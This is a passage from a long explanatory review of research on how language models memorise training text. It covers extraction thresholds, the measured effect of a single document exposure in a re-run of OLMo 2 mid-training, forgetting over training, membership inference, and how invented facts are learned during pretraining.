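Studies of pretraining usually start from a finished model and look for training texts that it can recite. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the beginning of a training text and counted the text as extractable if the model's continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. In the GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J, the share of extractable texts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely recited texts with only a few copies, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that models of this size rarely memorise text they see once.

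The largest model also completed more texts when given longer prompts. In a sample that over-represented repeated texts, it completed 33% after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A model that fails to complete a text from a short prompt may therefore still be able to complete it from a longer one.

An exact match can also overstate what a model memorised, since the model may produce a text it was not trained on. In an extreme example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), the prompt contained the whole text and an instruction to repeat it. The model reproduced 70.1% of the texts from its training data and 70.6% of comparable texts that were not in it.

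The same problem arises with ordinary prompts, because some text is predictable. Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of the texts, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), the larger Olmo 3 model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, but a reference model completed 1.2%. Olmo 3 succeeded where the reference model failed on only 0.5% of the functions.

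### The illusion of one-shot recitation

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that predictable and repeated text accounts for most apparent cases of reciting something after one exposure. They sampled texts that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model could recite for at least 32 tokens. About 94% of these occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They examined the remaining 6% by hand and sorted them into four types:

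| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Code whose variable names are already in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse with unusual spacing or punctuation |
| Pattern | 17% | A table of numbers that rise by one |
| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

The variations were repeated texts that a search for exact copies had undercounted. In other cases, a version of the model saved before training reached the text could already produce it.

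*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights could recite a significant number of the 1,000 sequences that its developers had removed from its pretraining data. In *Guess or Recall?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to sort memorised texts into types using the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The classifier often confused texts that had few copies with other types, which suggests that models have no distinct mechanism for reciting them. Eichin and colleagues, whose "recollected" texts had at most five copies, found a lot of boilerplate among their memorised sequences and questioned whether exact recitation of 32 tokens is a robust definition of memorisation.

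Huang and colleagues also tested one-shot recitation. They inserted a new 224-token text into one batch, trained for 200 steps, and every ten steps measured the longest exact continuation the model could produce. They repeated this with 16 texts and with shuffled versions of them. With 128 texts to a batch, the 6.9-billion-weight model reached an average of about 12 tokens at its best, compared with about 5 for the shuffled texts.

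The conditions favoured memorisation. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that point in pretraining. The text came in the first batch after a restart of the optimiser, when updates are unusually large. It also made up 1/128 of the batch, compared with about 0.01% of one of Pythia's real batches. Larger batches reduced recitation of the ordinary texts considerably. The score was also the best match from many different prompts, so some of the 12 tokens probably belonged to phrases the model could have guessed.

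### How many copies recitation takes

Researchers can avoid miscounting copies by inserting new texts into pretraining a known number of times. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* inserted book passages between 1 and 128 times while training models on 83 billion tokens, with 500 passages at each count. No model recited 50 tokens exactly from any passage it had seen fewer than eight times. At eight exposures, the largest model, with 8 billion weights, did so for two of the 500 passages, and the smaller models did so for none. At 128 exposures, the largest model recited 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 passages.

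Those tests used prompts from the very start of each passage. Recall fell sharply when the prompt began slightly later, so a tester who starts from the wrong place may miss text the model can recite.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted texts into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and measured both loss and recitation. On passages from Wikipedia, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a clearly lower loss after four copies, but a difference in exact recitation appeared only at 16.

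They also inserted questions and answers from standard tests of language models. A single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. On two of these, the candidate answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer, which is much like one of Orhan's recognition tests. One exposure can therefore have a measurable effect on recognition even at the end of a long pretraining run, at least on average over many examples, though the effect of one particular document is harder to detect.

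A single wrong word is enough to fail an exact-match test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a sequence that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

The training objective can matter as much as the number of copies. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained with a "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns to predict every word of a passage. It reports that neither model recited book passages any better after 128 exposures than after none, though training on at least 12 trillion tokens may also have helped by diluting the passages. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) tested the opposite kind of change, an objective that penalises unconfident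 predictions more heavily. This lowered the loss even on texts that occurred only once.

### Which texts a model recites

Even if most texts need many copies, a model can recite some after a single pass, which raises the question of how those texts differ. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million texts of 128 tokens each. It counted a text as memorised if the model completed 50 tokens exactly from a 50-token prompt, and excluded texts that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

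For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the share of memorised texts varied about 300-fold between datasets:

| Dataset | Texts memorised after one epoch |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Code | 2.56% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 4.09% |
| Enron company emails | 4.59% |

The researchers tested whether some texts are easier to learn by comparing each text's drop in loss after a single gradient step with the drops of texts that started with a similar loss. On web pages, books, mathematics and code, between 39% and 78% of the memorised texts were in the quarter whose loss dropped fastest, and at most 10% were in the slowest quarter. Up to 27% already had a loss below 0.1, so the model had little left to learn. Most of the memorised chatbot conversations, however, had a moderate or slow drop.

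How easily the model learned a text was related to how often eight-token fragments of the text's ending occurred in the model's pretraining data. For code, the median count was 97,500 for texts with a very low starting loss, 637 for texts whose loss dropped quickly, and 114 for texts whose loss dropped slowly.

Ease of learning does not fully explain which texts the model memorised. Memorised texts shared far more fragments with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other texts with a similar starting loss and one-step drop. Among mathematical pages with a fast drop, the median number of repeated fragments was 4,700 for memorised texts and 35 for the others. Enron emails did not fit this pattern when the researchers counted eight-token fragments, probably because nearly all of the emails contain standard headers and disclaimers, but they did fit it with 32-token fragments.

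This agrees well with Huang and colleagues. In a single pass, the model sees each complete text once, but it may see pieces of that text thousands of times, in which case the text is not a clean example of learning from one exposure.

The researchers also built a classifier from measurements they could make before fine-tuning, including the one-step drop. For the Pythia model, it ranked a memorised text above a non-memorised one between 90% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. On a new sample of web pages, the 1% it ranked highest contained about 95% of the texts the model later memorised. A developer could therefore inspect or remove the highest-ranked texts before training.

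### Why the results differ so much

The experiments used very different conditions:

| Experiment | Training | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan | Fine-tuning on 600 sentences, with settings chosen for memory | Right after the last epoch | Near-perfect recognition after 1 exposure and recall after 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | One exposure in a batch of up to 128 | Every 10 steps for 200 steps | About 12 exact tokens at best in a batch of 128 |
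| *Predicting Memorization* | One epoch on a million texts, at least 1,024 to a batch | End of the epoch | 50 exact tokens for 0.015% to 4.6% of texts |
| Wei and colleagues | Pretraining on 100 billion tokens | End of pretraining | Lower loss after 4 copies, exact recitation after 16 |
| *Positional Fragility in LLMs* | Pretraining on 83 billion tokens | End of pretraining | No 50 exact tokens below 8 exposures |

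Measured recall depends heavily on how long a match the test requires. Half of a typical blog sentence is perhaps a dozen tokens, whereas the extraction studies mostly require 50. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each token right, it would complete 12 tokens 54% of the time but 50 tokens only 8% of the time. Huang and colleagues' 12 tokens would be enough to finish many of Orhan's sentences, so the two sets of results are closer than "near-perfect recall" and "illusion" suggest. Recognition is easier still, because even a small drop in loss can give a studied text a lower loss than its foil.

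The effect of each exposure also differs between Orhan's experiment and pretraining. Orhan chose the learning rate and batch size to maximise it, while a text in pretraining shares its batch with millions of other tokens. The learning rate mattered even within one epoch in Howard and Whitaker's experiment, where the model barely memorised the batches it saw when the rate was low.

Later training removes much of what the model learned. Wei and colleagues tested this in models with 1 billion weights by inserting texts only during certain parts of pretraining. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that saw the same copies spread throughout training.

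The short-term results are harder to reconcile. Recall in Orhan's experiment collapsed within about ten updates, but in Huang and colleagues' experiment it did not peak until about 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Huang and colleagues think the optimiser's momentum probably caused the delay. The training after the exposure also differed, with Huang and colleagues continuing on Pythia's ordinary pretraining data and Orhan switching from blog sentences to news articles. If Orhan kept the high learning rate that helped the model learn the sentences quickly, it would also have helped the news articles overwrite them.

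## The trace one document leaves in a full training run

Most of the experiments so far tested a model soon after an exposure or used models trained for the purpose. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied how much of one document remains in a model trained with a developer's ordinary recipe. They repeated the whole mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced a small part of the text with documents they had chosen.

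### Re-running a model's mid-training

The institute pretrained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 50 billion more, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over 23,852 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. It published the data, the random seed that set the data's order, and the weights from just before mid-training. Banaei and colleagues could so start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order, except where they substituted other text.

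Their documents were mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages, and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They grouped documents from the same source by length, sorted each group by how well the model already predicted the text, and paired adjacent documents. For each of the 7,814 pairs, they randomly chose one document to insert into the training data and held out the other. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens in the new run.

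The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and one was inserted once. To make sure documents were new, the researchers searched the data from both training stages for matching passages of 40 words or more and replaced 156 documents that had one. Shorter or reworded matches may remain.

The reference model was the institute's own run from the same seed, which had trained on identical text apart from the substituted passages. A document's gain is the amount by which its loss is lower in the new model than in the reference model:

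$$\tau(d)=\ell(d;\theta_{\text{reference}})-\ell(d;\theta_{\text{new}})$$

The effect of an exposure is the average difference in gain between the inserted and held-out documents of the *N* pairs:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\tau(d_i^{\text{inserted}})-\tau(d_i^{\text{held out}})\Big]$$

Suppose an inserted physics paper has a gain of 0.065 nats per token and its partner, which neither model has seen, has a gain of 0.042. The exposure accounts for 0.023 of the first paper's gain, and the other 0.042 is an improvement that both papers share. The papers in one pair may differ in other ways, but the coin flips make those differences cancel over thousands of pairs.

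### What one exposure adds

One exposure lowered the loss on a document by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), making each token about 2.2% more likely on average. In 85.4% of the pairs, the loss fell more on the inserted document than on its partner.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the total is 22.1 nats, which makes the text about 4 billion times as likely ($e^{22.1}$). The model is still nowhere near reciting it, because the probability of any particular 1,000-token text starts out tiny. If the loss starts at 2.5 nats per token, the probability rises from about one in 10¹⁰⁸⁶ to about one in 10¹⁰⁷⁶. The thirty-token sentence about the Port Ellery lighthouse would become about twice as likely.

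An effect this small is easy to miss without many documents. Speck and Shepard could not have reliably detected a final difference of this size.

The figure of 0.0221 is probably higher than it would be for a typical document in the training data. Each inserted document began at the start of a 4,096-token training window, and the researchers split it at the same points when they measured the loss. An ordinary document can begin anywhere in a window, after unrelated text. The exposures also came in the last 1.2% of pretraining and mid-training, so at most 50 billion tokens followed them, whereas trillions follow an exposure early in pretraining. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat pretraining and studied only one model, which is small by current standards.

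### Why unseen papers gained too

Documents that neither model had trained on also had a lower loss in the new model, particularly if they came from arXiv:

| Source | Average gain of unseen documents | Extra gain from one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 | 0.0232 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 | 0.018 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 | 0.0251 |

About 65% of an inserted arXiv paper's total gain therefore did not come from training on that paper. Most of that share probably came from training on the other papers. Scientific papers share vocabulary, citation styles and ways of stating results, so a training step on one changes the weights in ways that also help with others. In the first-order rule for a training step, this effect is the sum over the other texts in the batch, and here it accumulated over the whole run.

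The training data included roughly 7,000 inserted copies of arXiv papers, counting repeats. If these caused all of the improvement on the unseen papers, each copy contributed about 0.000006 nats per token, around one four-thousandth of the effect of training on the paper itself. Together, the copies would have had a larger effect than that direct training.

The amount of inserted text explains only part of the pattern. ArXiv papers supplied 90% of the inserted tokens and gained the most, but the researchers inserted more edited versions of older Wikipedia pages than new Wikipedia pages, and the edited versions gained less. The two runs also used different numbers of processors and slightly different software, which may account for some of the shift.

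Part of a document's trace also carries over to a different version of the same document. For 271 pairs of papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text derived from the LaTeX source, the markup a paper is written in, then measured the loss on text extracted from the PDF. The effect on the PDF text was 35% as large as on the LaTeX text, though with so few papers the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 53%.

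### From one exposure to thirty-two

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers several times, in different batches. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures:

| Exposures | Effect in nats per token | Effect per exposure | Increase in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 | 8.3% |
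| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 | 107% |

The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of exposures, with no sign of diminishing returns within this range. A fitted power law had an exponent of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.04. The figures for repeated papers are less precise than the one for a single exposure because they come from fewer pairs, about 100 for each number of exposures up to 16 and 40 for 32.

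The spacing of the copies seemed to matter little. For 60 pairs, the model saw all four copies within 1% of the run, and the effect was 0.0757 nats, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread more widely.

Steady growth in this measure is compatible with the sharp thresholds that researchers find for recitation. At 0.02 nats per token, each exposure lowers the total loss on a 50-token passage by about 1 nat, which makes the passage 2.7 times as likely. A passage with an initial loss of 2.5 nats per token starts at a total of 125 nats and would still be at about 89 after 32 exposures, far too high for the model to recite it. A passage that the model already predicts well could become recitable much sooner. This may be why Wei and colleagues saw a lower loss after four copies but no difference in exact recitation until sixteen.

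### Why the finished model seems to have forgotten nothing

Documents inserted early in mid-training affected the finished model about as much as documents inserted late. Over the first 90% of the run, the final effect rose by only 0.00036 nats for every 1,000 steps later a document was inserted. From the finished model alone, one might conclude that it had kept everything it learned from a document through 45 billion tokens of further training.

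Both runs saved the model every 1,000 steps, so Banaei and colleagues could follow each document's effect from before its exposure to the end of training. The effect was almost exactly zero until the exposure, then jumped, then declined. After each insertion, the two models trained on the same text apart from the other inserted documents, so the decline did not come from the reference model catching up.

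| Time of exposure | Effect at first measurement | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The learning rate was high for early documents, so one exposure changed the weights a lot, but up to 23,000 further steps then erased most of the effect. Late documents changed the weights much less because the learning rate was close to zero, but little training followed to erase that change. The effects of the learning rate and of later training nearly cancelled out.

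Across all the documents, 68% of the first measured effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each 1,000 steps is about 2.1 billion tokens. These figures overstate retention because the first saved version of the model came an average of 495 steps after exposure, when some of the effect had already faded. The delay probably also hides part of the difference between early and late documents. The average learning rate was about eleven times higher for the early group, but the first measured effect was only four times higher.

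The cancellation depends on how the learning rate changes during training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured the loss of finished models with up to 3.9 billion weights on every training batch, in the original order. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the finished model had the lowest loss on batches from before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end.

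They predict this pattern partly from how much of each update survives AdamW's weight decay. With learning rate $\eta_i$ at step *i*, weight decay λ and *T* steps in all, the contribution of step *i* to the final weights is proportional to

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

For the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, the product is about 0.91 even for the earliest steps, so weight decay removed less than a tenth of any update. But documents from the first 4,000 steps lost at least 79% of their initial effect. Most of the forgetting must therefore have come from later updates that moved the weights in conflicting directions or changed how the model used them. Bergsma and colleagues account for this with a second factor in their prediction that reduces the influence of early batches.

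### Does position in training predict what a model memorises?

An earlier, widely cited result also suggested that when a model sees a text during training makes no difference to whether it memorises it. In *Pythia*, which introduced the models of that name, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) expected the models to memorise text from late in training more often. They gave the finished 12-billion-weight model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, as expected for events that occur at random at a constant rate. They concluded that a developer cannot prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training.

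Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same family of models but measured how probable each text was to the model. They measured how much this probability changed for a group of training texts between just before an exposure and some later point, then compared that with the change for unseen texts over the same period. The immediate effect of an exposure rose and fell with the learning rate. Much of it later disappeared, and the texts seen most recently had left the strongest trace. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods.

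The difference in measures may be enough to explain it. Huang and colleagues found that most of what a Pythia model can recite is repeated or predictable text. If a model has seen a licence notice thousands of times, we can infer almost nothing from the position of one copy about when the model learned it. Biderman and colleagues got the same result for a model trained on deduplicated data, but removing near-identical documents would still leave passages that recur in otherwise different documents. A Poisson fit can also miss a gradual change in the rate of memorisation over training.

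Lesci and colleagues found that recent texts left the strongest trace, while Banaei and colleagues found almost no dependence on position. The reason for this difference is less clear, but it could be the timing of the final measurement. Lesci and colleagues stopped at step 95,000 of 143,000, the end of the first pass through the data, when the learning rate was still falling. The latest texts therefore had a stronger effect than they would have had at a learning rate near zero, and that effect had little time to fade. If a developer wants a model to forget a document, placing it early helps in some training schedules, but the benefit can almost vanish by the end, as it did in OLMo's mid-training.

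### What remains after training as a chatbot

Banaei and colleagues next put both models through the institute's recipe for turning OLMo 2 1B into a chatbot, using the same data in the same order. The recipe starts with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The last stages are reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

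The average effect of an exposure fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats after fine-tuning, then rose to 0.0199 after DPO. In the version that corresponds to the released chatbot, it was 0.0196, or 89% of the original effect. So much of the effect probably survived because these later stages used lower learning rates than mid-training. Fine-tuning, which caused the only large drop, used a rate that decayed from 40% of mid-training's starting rate. The peak rate for DPO was 30 times lower than mid-training's, and the rate for reinforcement learning was about 150 times lower.

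DPO seems to have magnified the differences between the two models generally, since the spread of the results across pairs grew by 44% while the average effect grew by 28%. The rise during DPO is therefore not evidence that the model relearned the documents. The traces of individual documents also changed more than the average suggests. The correlation between a pair's result before and after the whole recipe was only 0.32, so many documents with a strong trace after mid-training had a weak one in the chatbot, and vice versa.

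### Why one document is rarely identifiable

An author may want to know whether a company trained a model on a particular article. Researchers call this problem membership inference. A typical test gives each document a score and flags those above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more documents that were in the training data.

Banaei and colleagues scored each document by its gain. A randomly chosen inserted document scored higher than a randomly chosen held-out one 76.7% of the time (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.767), while guessing would give 50%. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of held-out documents were wrongly flagged, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

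This is because the gains of unseen documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats, which is more than the 0.0221 nats that an exposure adds. An inserted document with a typical gain therefore looks like an unseen document that happened to benefit from the rest of the training. Only an inserted document with an exceptionally large gain stands out.

False alarms matter even more when few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose someone tests 100,000 documents and the model trained on 200 of them. The test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 998.

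Some kinds of document are much easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test identified 52% of StackExchange posts but 5.5% of arXiv papers, although one exposure had about the same average effect on both. The posts are short and formulaic, and their scores varied less. A second score, which also accounts for how much the gain varies between tokens in a document, raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8% with one threshold for all sources, and from 16.5% to 31.4% with separate thresholds. Banaei and colleagues chose only the simple score in advance and added these refinements later.

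Using more text from the same document improves detection only up to a point. For long arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Repeated exposure improves detection far more. The detection rate for arXiv papers was 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The rates for repeated papers are rough because each group had about 100 pairs, so one or two unseen papers determined each threshold.

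A test can also detect that a model trained on a document even when the model is very unlikely to recite it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,000 texts that its test most strongly flagged as training data for a model with 140 million weights. The model had trained on 713 of them. For the one it was most likely to recite, a tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the 50-token continuation once.

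### Why thirteen pairs are enough

It takes few documents to show that a model trained on a collection. A publisher might have 13 articles that it suspects were in the training data and 13 similar ones that certainly were not. For one pair, the difference in gain has a mean of 0.0221 nats, which is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309/√13, or 0.0086, so the mean is more than two and a half times the standard deviation.

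The usual formula for the number of pairs is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.0221/0.0309}\right)^2\approx 12.1$$

which rounds up to 13. The first number in the numerator limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting real training. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 of their pairs at random, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws.

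These 13 pairs came from an experiment run under favourable conditions. A real publisher would need a suitable reference model and unseen articles that match the suspected ones in subject and difficulty.

### How much depends on the reference model

Nobody outside an experiment like this one has a copy of the suspect model that differs only in the documents under suspicion. Banaei and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with references that an outsider might obtain:

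| Reference model | AUC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None | 0.517 to 0.566 | 1.2% to 1.6% | not estimated |

Changing the data order had little effect. On unseen documents, two of the institute's own runs with different seeds had almost the same average loss, and the differences on single documents had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats. Someone with the developer's data and recipe could therefore train a reference almost as good as the ideal one. But most companies don't publish their training data, and Banaei and colleagues did not test a reference trained on an imperfect reconstruction.

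The model from before mid-training is a poor reference because the suspect model has since trained on 50 billion tokens of other text. Tests without a reference model mostly measure how predictable a document is, and they did little better than guessing because the documents in each pair were about equally predictable beforehand.

Even many reference models may not be enough to identify single documents. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 reference models for each test, each on a random half of a large set of web pages. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models with 10 million to 1 billion weights that made one pass through about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb. It could be higher with less data. A model with 140 million weights reached 0.753 after one pass through about a million texts, roughly a seventh of what the rule prescribes for its size. Repetition also raised the AUC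 of a model with 44 million weights, from 0.620 after one pass through a dataset to 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that need no reference model on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68, which is better than the near-chance results in the table. However, the study matched seen and unseen texts by quality, date and vocabulary where possible, but not by how well the model predicted them before training, so some of the apparent detection may reflect how predictable the texts were. Scores improved up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off, so document-level detection may be somewhat easier in models larger than the one Banaei and colleagues studied.

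When Shi and colleagues deliberately used seen and unseen texts that differed in other ways, the AUC of methods that had not learned from labelled examples changed by as much as 0.42. Averaging over more documents does not remove the bias these differences cause. Banaei and colleagues compared the gains of 13 arXiv papers that neither of their models had trained on with those of unseen StackExchange posts. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the new model had trained on the papers.

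## Why reading a fact once rarely makes it usable

Orhan's fine-tuned models could often recite a sentence after seeing it three times, but that does not mean they could use the fact in it. To answer "Who once painted a lighthouse green over a bet?", a model must recall the beginning of the Port Ellery sentence from its end, but training on the sentence only gives it practice at predicting the end from the beginning.

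### Invented facts in a half-trained model

Much of the current account of how facts become usable comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, on the original data. They inserted 120 passages into this data that GPT-4 had written about invented people, places and events. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a statesman called Zorgon.

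The passages were split into three groups of 40. The model saw the first group once, the second ten times word for word, and the third ten times in different wording each time. Repetitions were 100 training steps apart, and each batch contained about 4 million tokens. After 1,000 steps the insertions stopped, and ordinary pretraining continued for another 1,500.

Each passage came with fifteen unfinished sentences, and the researchers tracked the log-probability the model gave to the correct ending. Five were copied from the passage to test wording, such as one stating that Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". Another five paraphrased those sentences to test meaning, for example by saying that Mars "experienced substantial political transformation". The last five required the model to combine information from several sentences, for example to name the treaty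 that resulted from Mars's diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter.

The log-probability of the correct endings jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The jump was largest on the wording tests, smaller on the meaning tests and smallest on the combination tests. The gains accumulated over ten exposures and faded once the insertions stopped.

### Measuring the gain and its loss

Chang and colleagues defined one measure for the jump and another for how much of it lasts. Let $s(q;\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct ending of test sentence *q*. The *i*-th exposure comes at step $t_i$, and $t_i^*$ is the step within the next 50 at which the log-probability peaks. They used the peak because Adam's momentum spreads the effect of a batch over many steps. Effectivity is the size of the jump:

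$$\mathcal{E}(q,i)=s(q;\theta_{t_i^*})-s(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

Retainability is the share of the total gain from all *N* exposures that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t)=\frac{s(q;\theta_{t_N^*+t})-s(q;\theta_{t_1})}{s(q;\theta_{t_N^*})-s(q;\theta_{t_1})}$$

Suppose the log-probability of "Zorgon's leadership" is −9 before the first exposure, −6 at the last peak and −8.1 some time later. The model has kept 0.9 of the 3 nats it gained, so retainability is 0.3.

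Plotted against the logarithm of time, retainability fell along a nearly straight line. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula they fitted is logarithmic:

$$\mathcal{R}(t)\approx a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)$$

The decay constant *a* is the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, and τ is the time when none of the gain is left. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its values for *a* and τ are consistent only with base 10.) For the model with 7 billion weights, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, *a* was 0.25 on the wording tests for verbatim passages, and the line reached zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. According to this line, the model keeps 60% of the peak gain after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

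The zero point is an extrapolation, since the measurements stopped after about 1,500 steps, when roughly 30% of the gain remained. Rescaled to start at Banaei and colleagues' first measurement, the line stays within about four percentage points of the retention they found over a much longer period, which is close given that they used a different model, measure and learning rate. But after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, the line gives 15% where they found 19%, which suggests that forgetting may slow down enough for some of the gain to remain after the line reaches zero.

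### Why widely spaced exposures do not add up

If each gain fades, a fact has to come round again before the last gain is gone. To see how much difference the spacing makes, suppose that every exposure adds the same gain and that each gain fades separately along the line above. Banaei and colleagues' finding that the effect of repeated exposures grows in proportion to their number makes this a reasonable simplification. Just before the next exposure, with *k* counting back through the earlier ones, the total left from exposures spaced *d* steps apart is

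$$S(d)=\sum_{k\,:\,kd<\tau} a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{kd}\right)$$

measured in multiples of a single gain. With exposures every 1,000 steps, 35% of the latest gain is left, 27% of the one before, 23% of the one before that, and so on back to 25,000 steps, for a total of 2.4 gains. The last column of the table assumes that each exposure adds 0.2 nats to an answer that starts with a probability of 0.1%.

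| Steps between exposures | Exposures in 2 trillion tokens | Share of the latest gain left | Total left, in single gains | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4,800 | 60% | 26.7 | 21% |
| 1,000 | about 480 | 35% | 2.4 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | about 48 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.10% |
| 25,000 | about 19 | 0% | 0 | 0.10% |

Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures to a fact at which gains still accumulate. They suggest that a model never learns facts that recur at longer intervals, however long pretraining lasts. A model could therefore see such a fact nineteen times during pretraining and be no more likely to know it than if it had never seen it.

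The example also implies, though they don't discuss it, that a longer run at the same frequency wouldn't help a fact in the second row either. At any fixed spacing, the total stops growing once earlier gains fade as fast as new ones arrive. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because the learning rate falls and learning one fact can reinforce related ones.

Batch size also changes the threshold. When Chang and colleagues made the batches sixteen times smaller, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the threshold for verbatim passages on the wording tests fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of this drop comes from each step containing fewer tokens. Counted in training steps, the threshold fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. Chang and colleagues interpreted the drop as an advantage of large batches, but they had also restarted the optimiser for the small-batch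 runs.

### Rare facts and the number of sightings

Models know rare facts much less well than common ones. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million weights on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each of thousands of facts, such as who makes the Boeing 747, they counted the sentences in the training text that mention both halves of the fact. Then they tested whether the model gave the true statement a higher probability than versions with a wrong answer. Accuracy was between 26% and 33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and between 79% and 89% for the rest.

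They summarised the relation with a curve, where *x* is the number of sentences and α differs between models:

$$F(x)=1-\frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

For the best model, α was 0.12, which gives an expected accuracy of 12% for a fact that never appears, 19% after one sentence, 34% after ten and 49% after a hundred. The sentence count is rough because two names can appear together in a sentence that doesn't state the fact, and a sentence can state the fact using a pronoun instead of a name.

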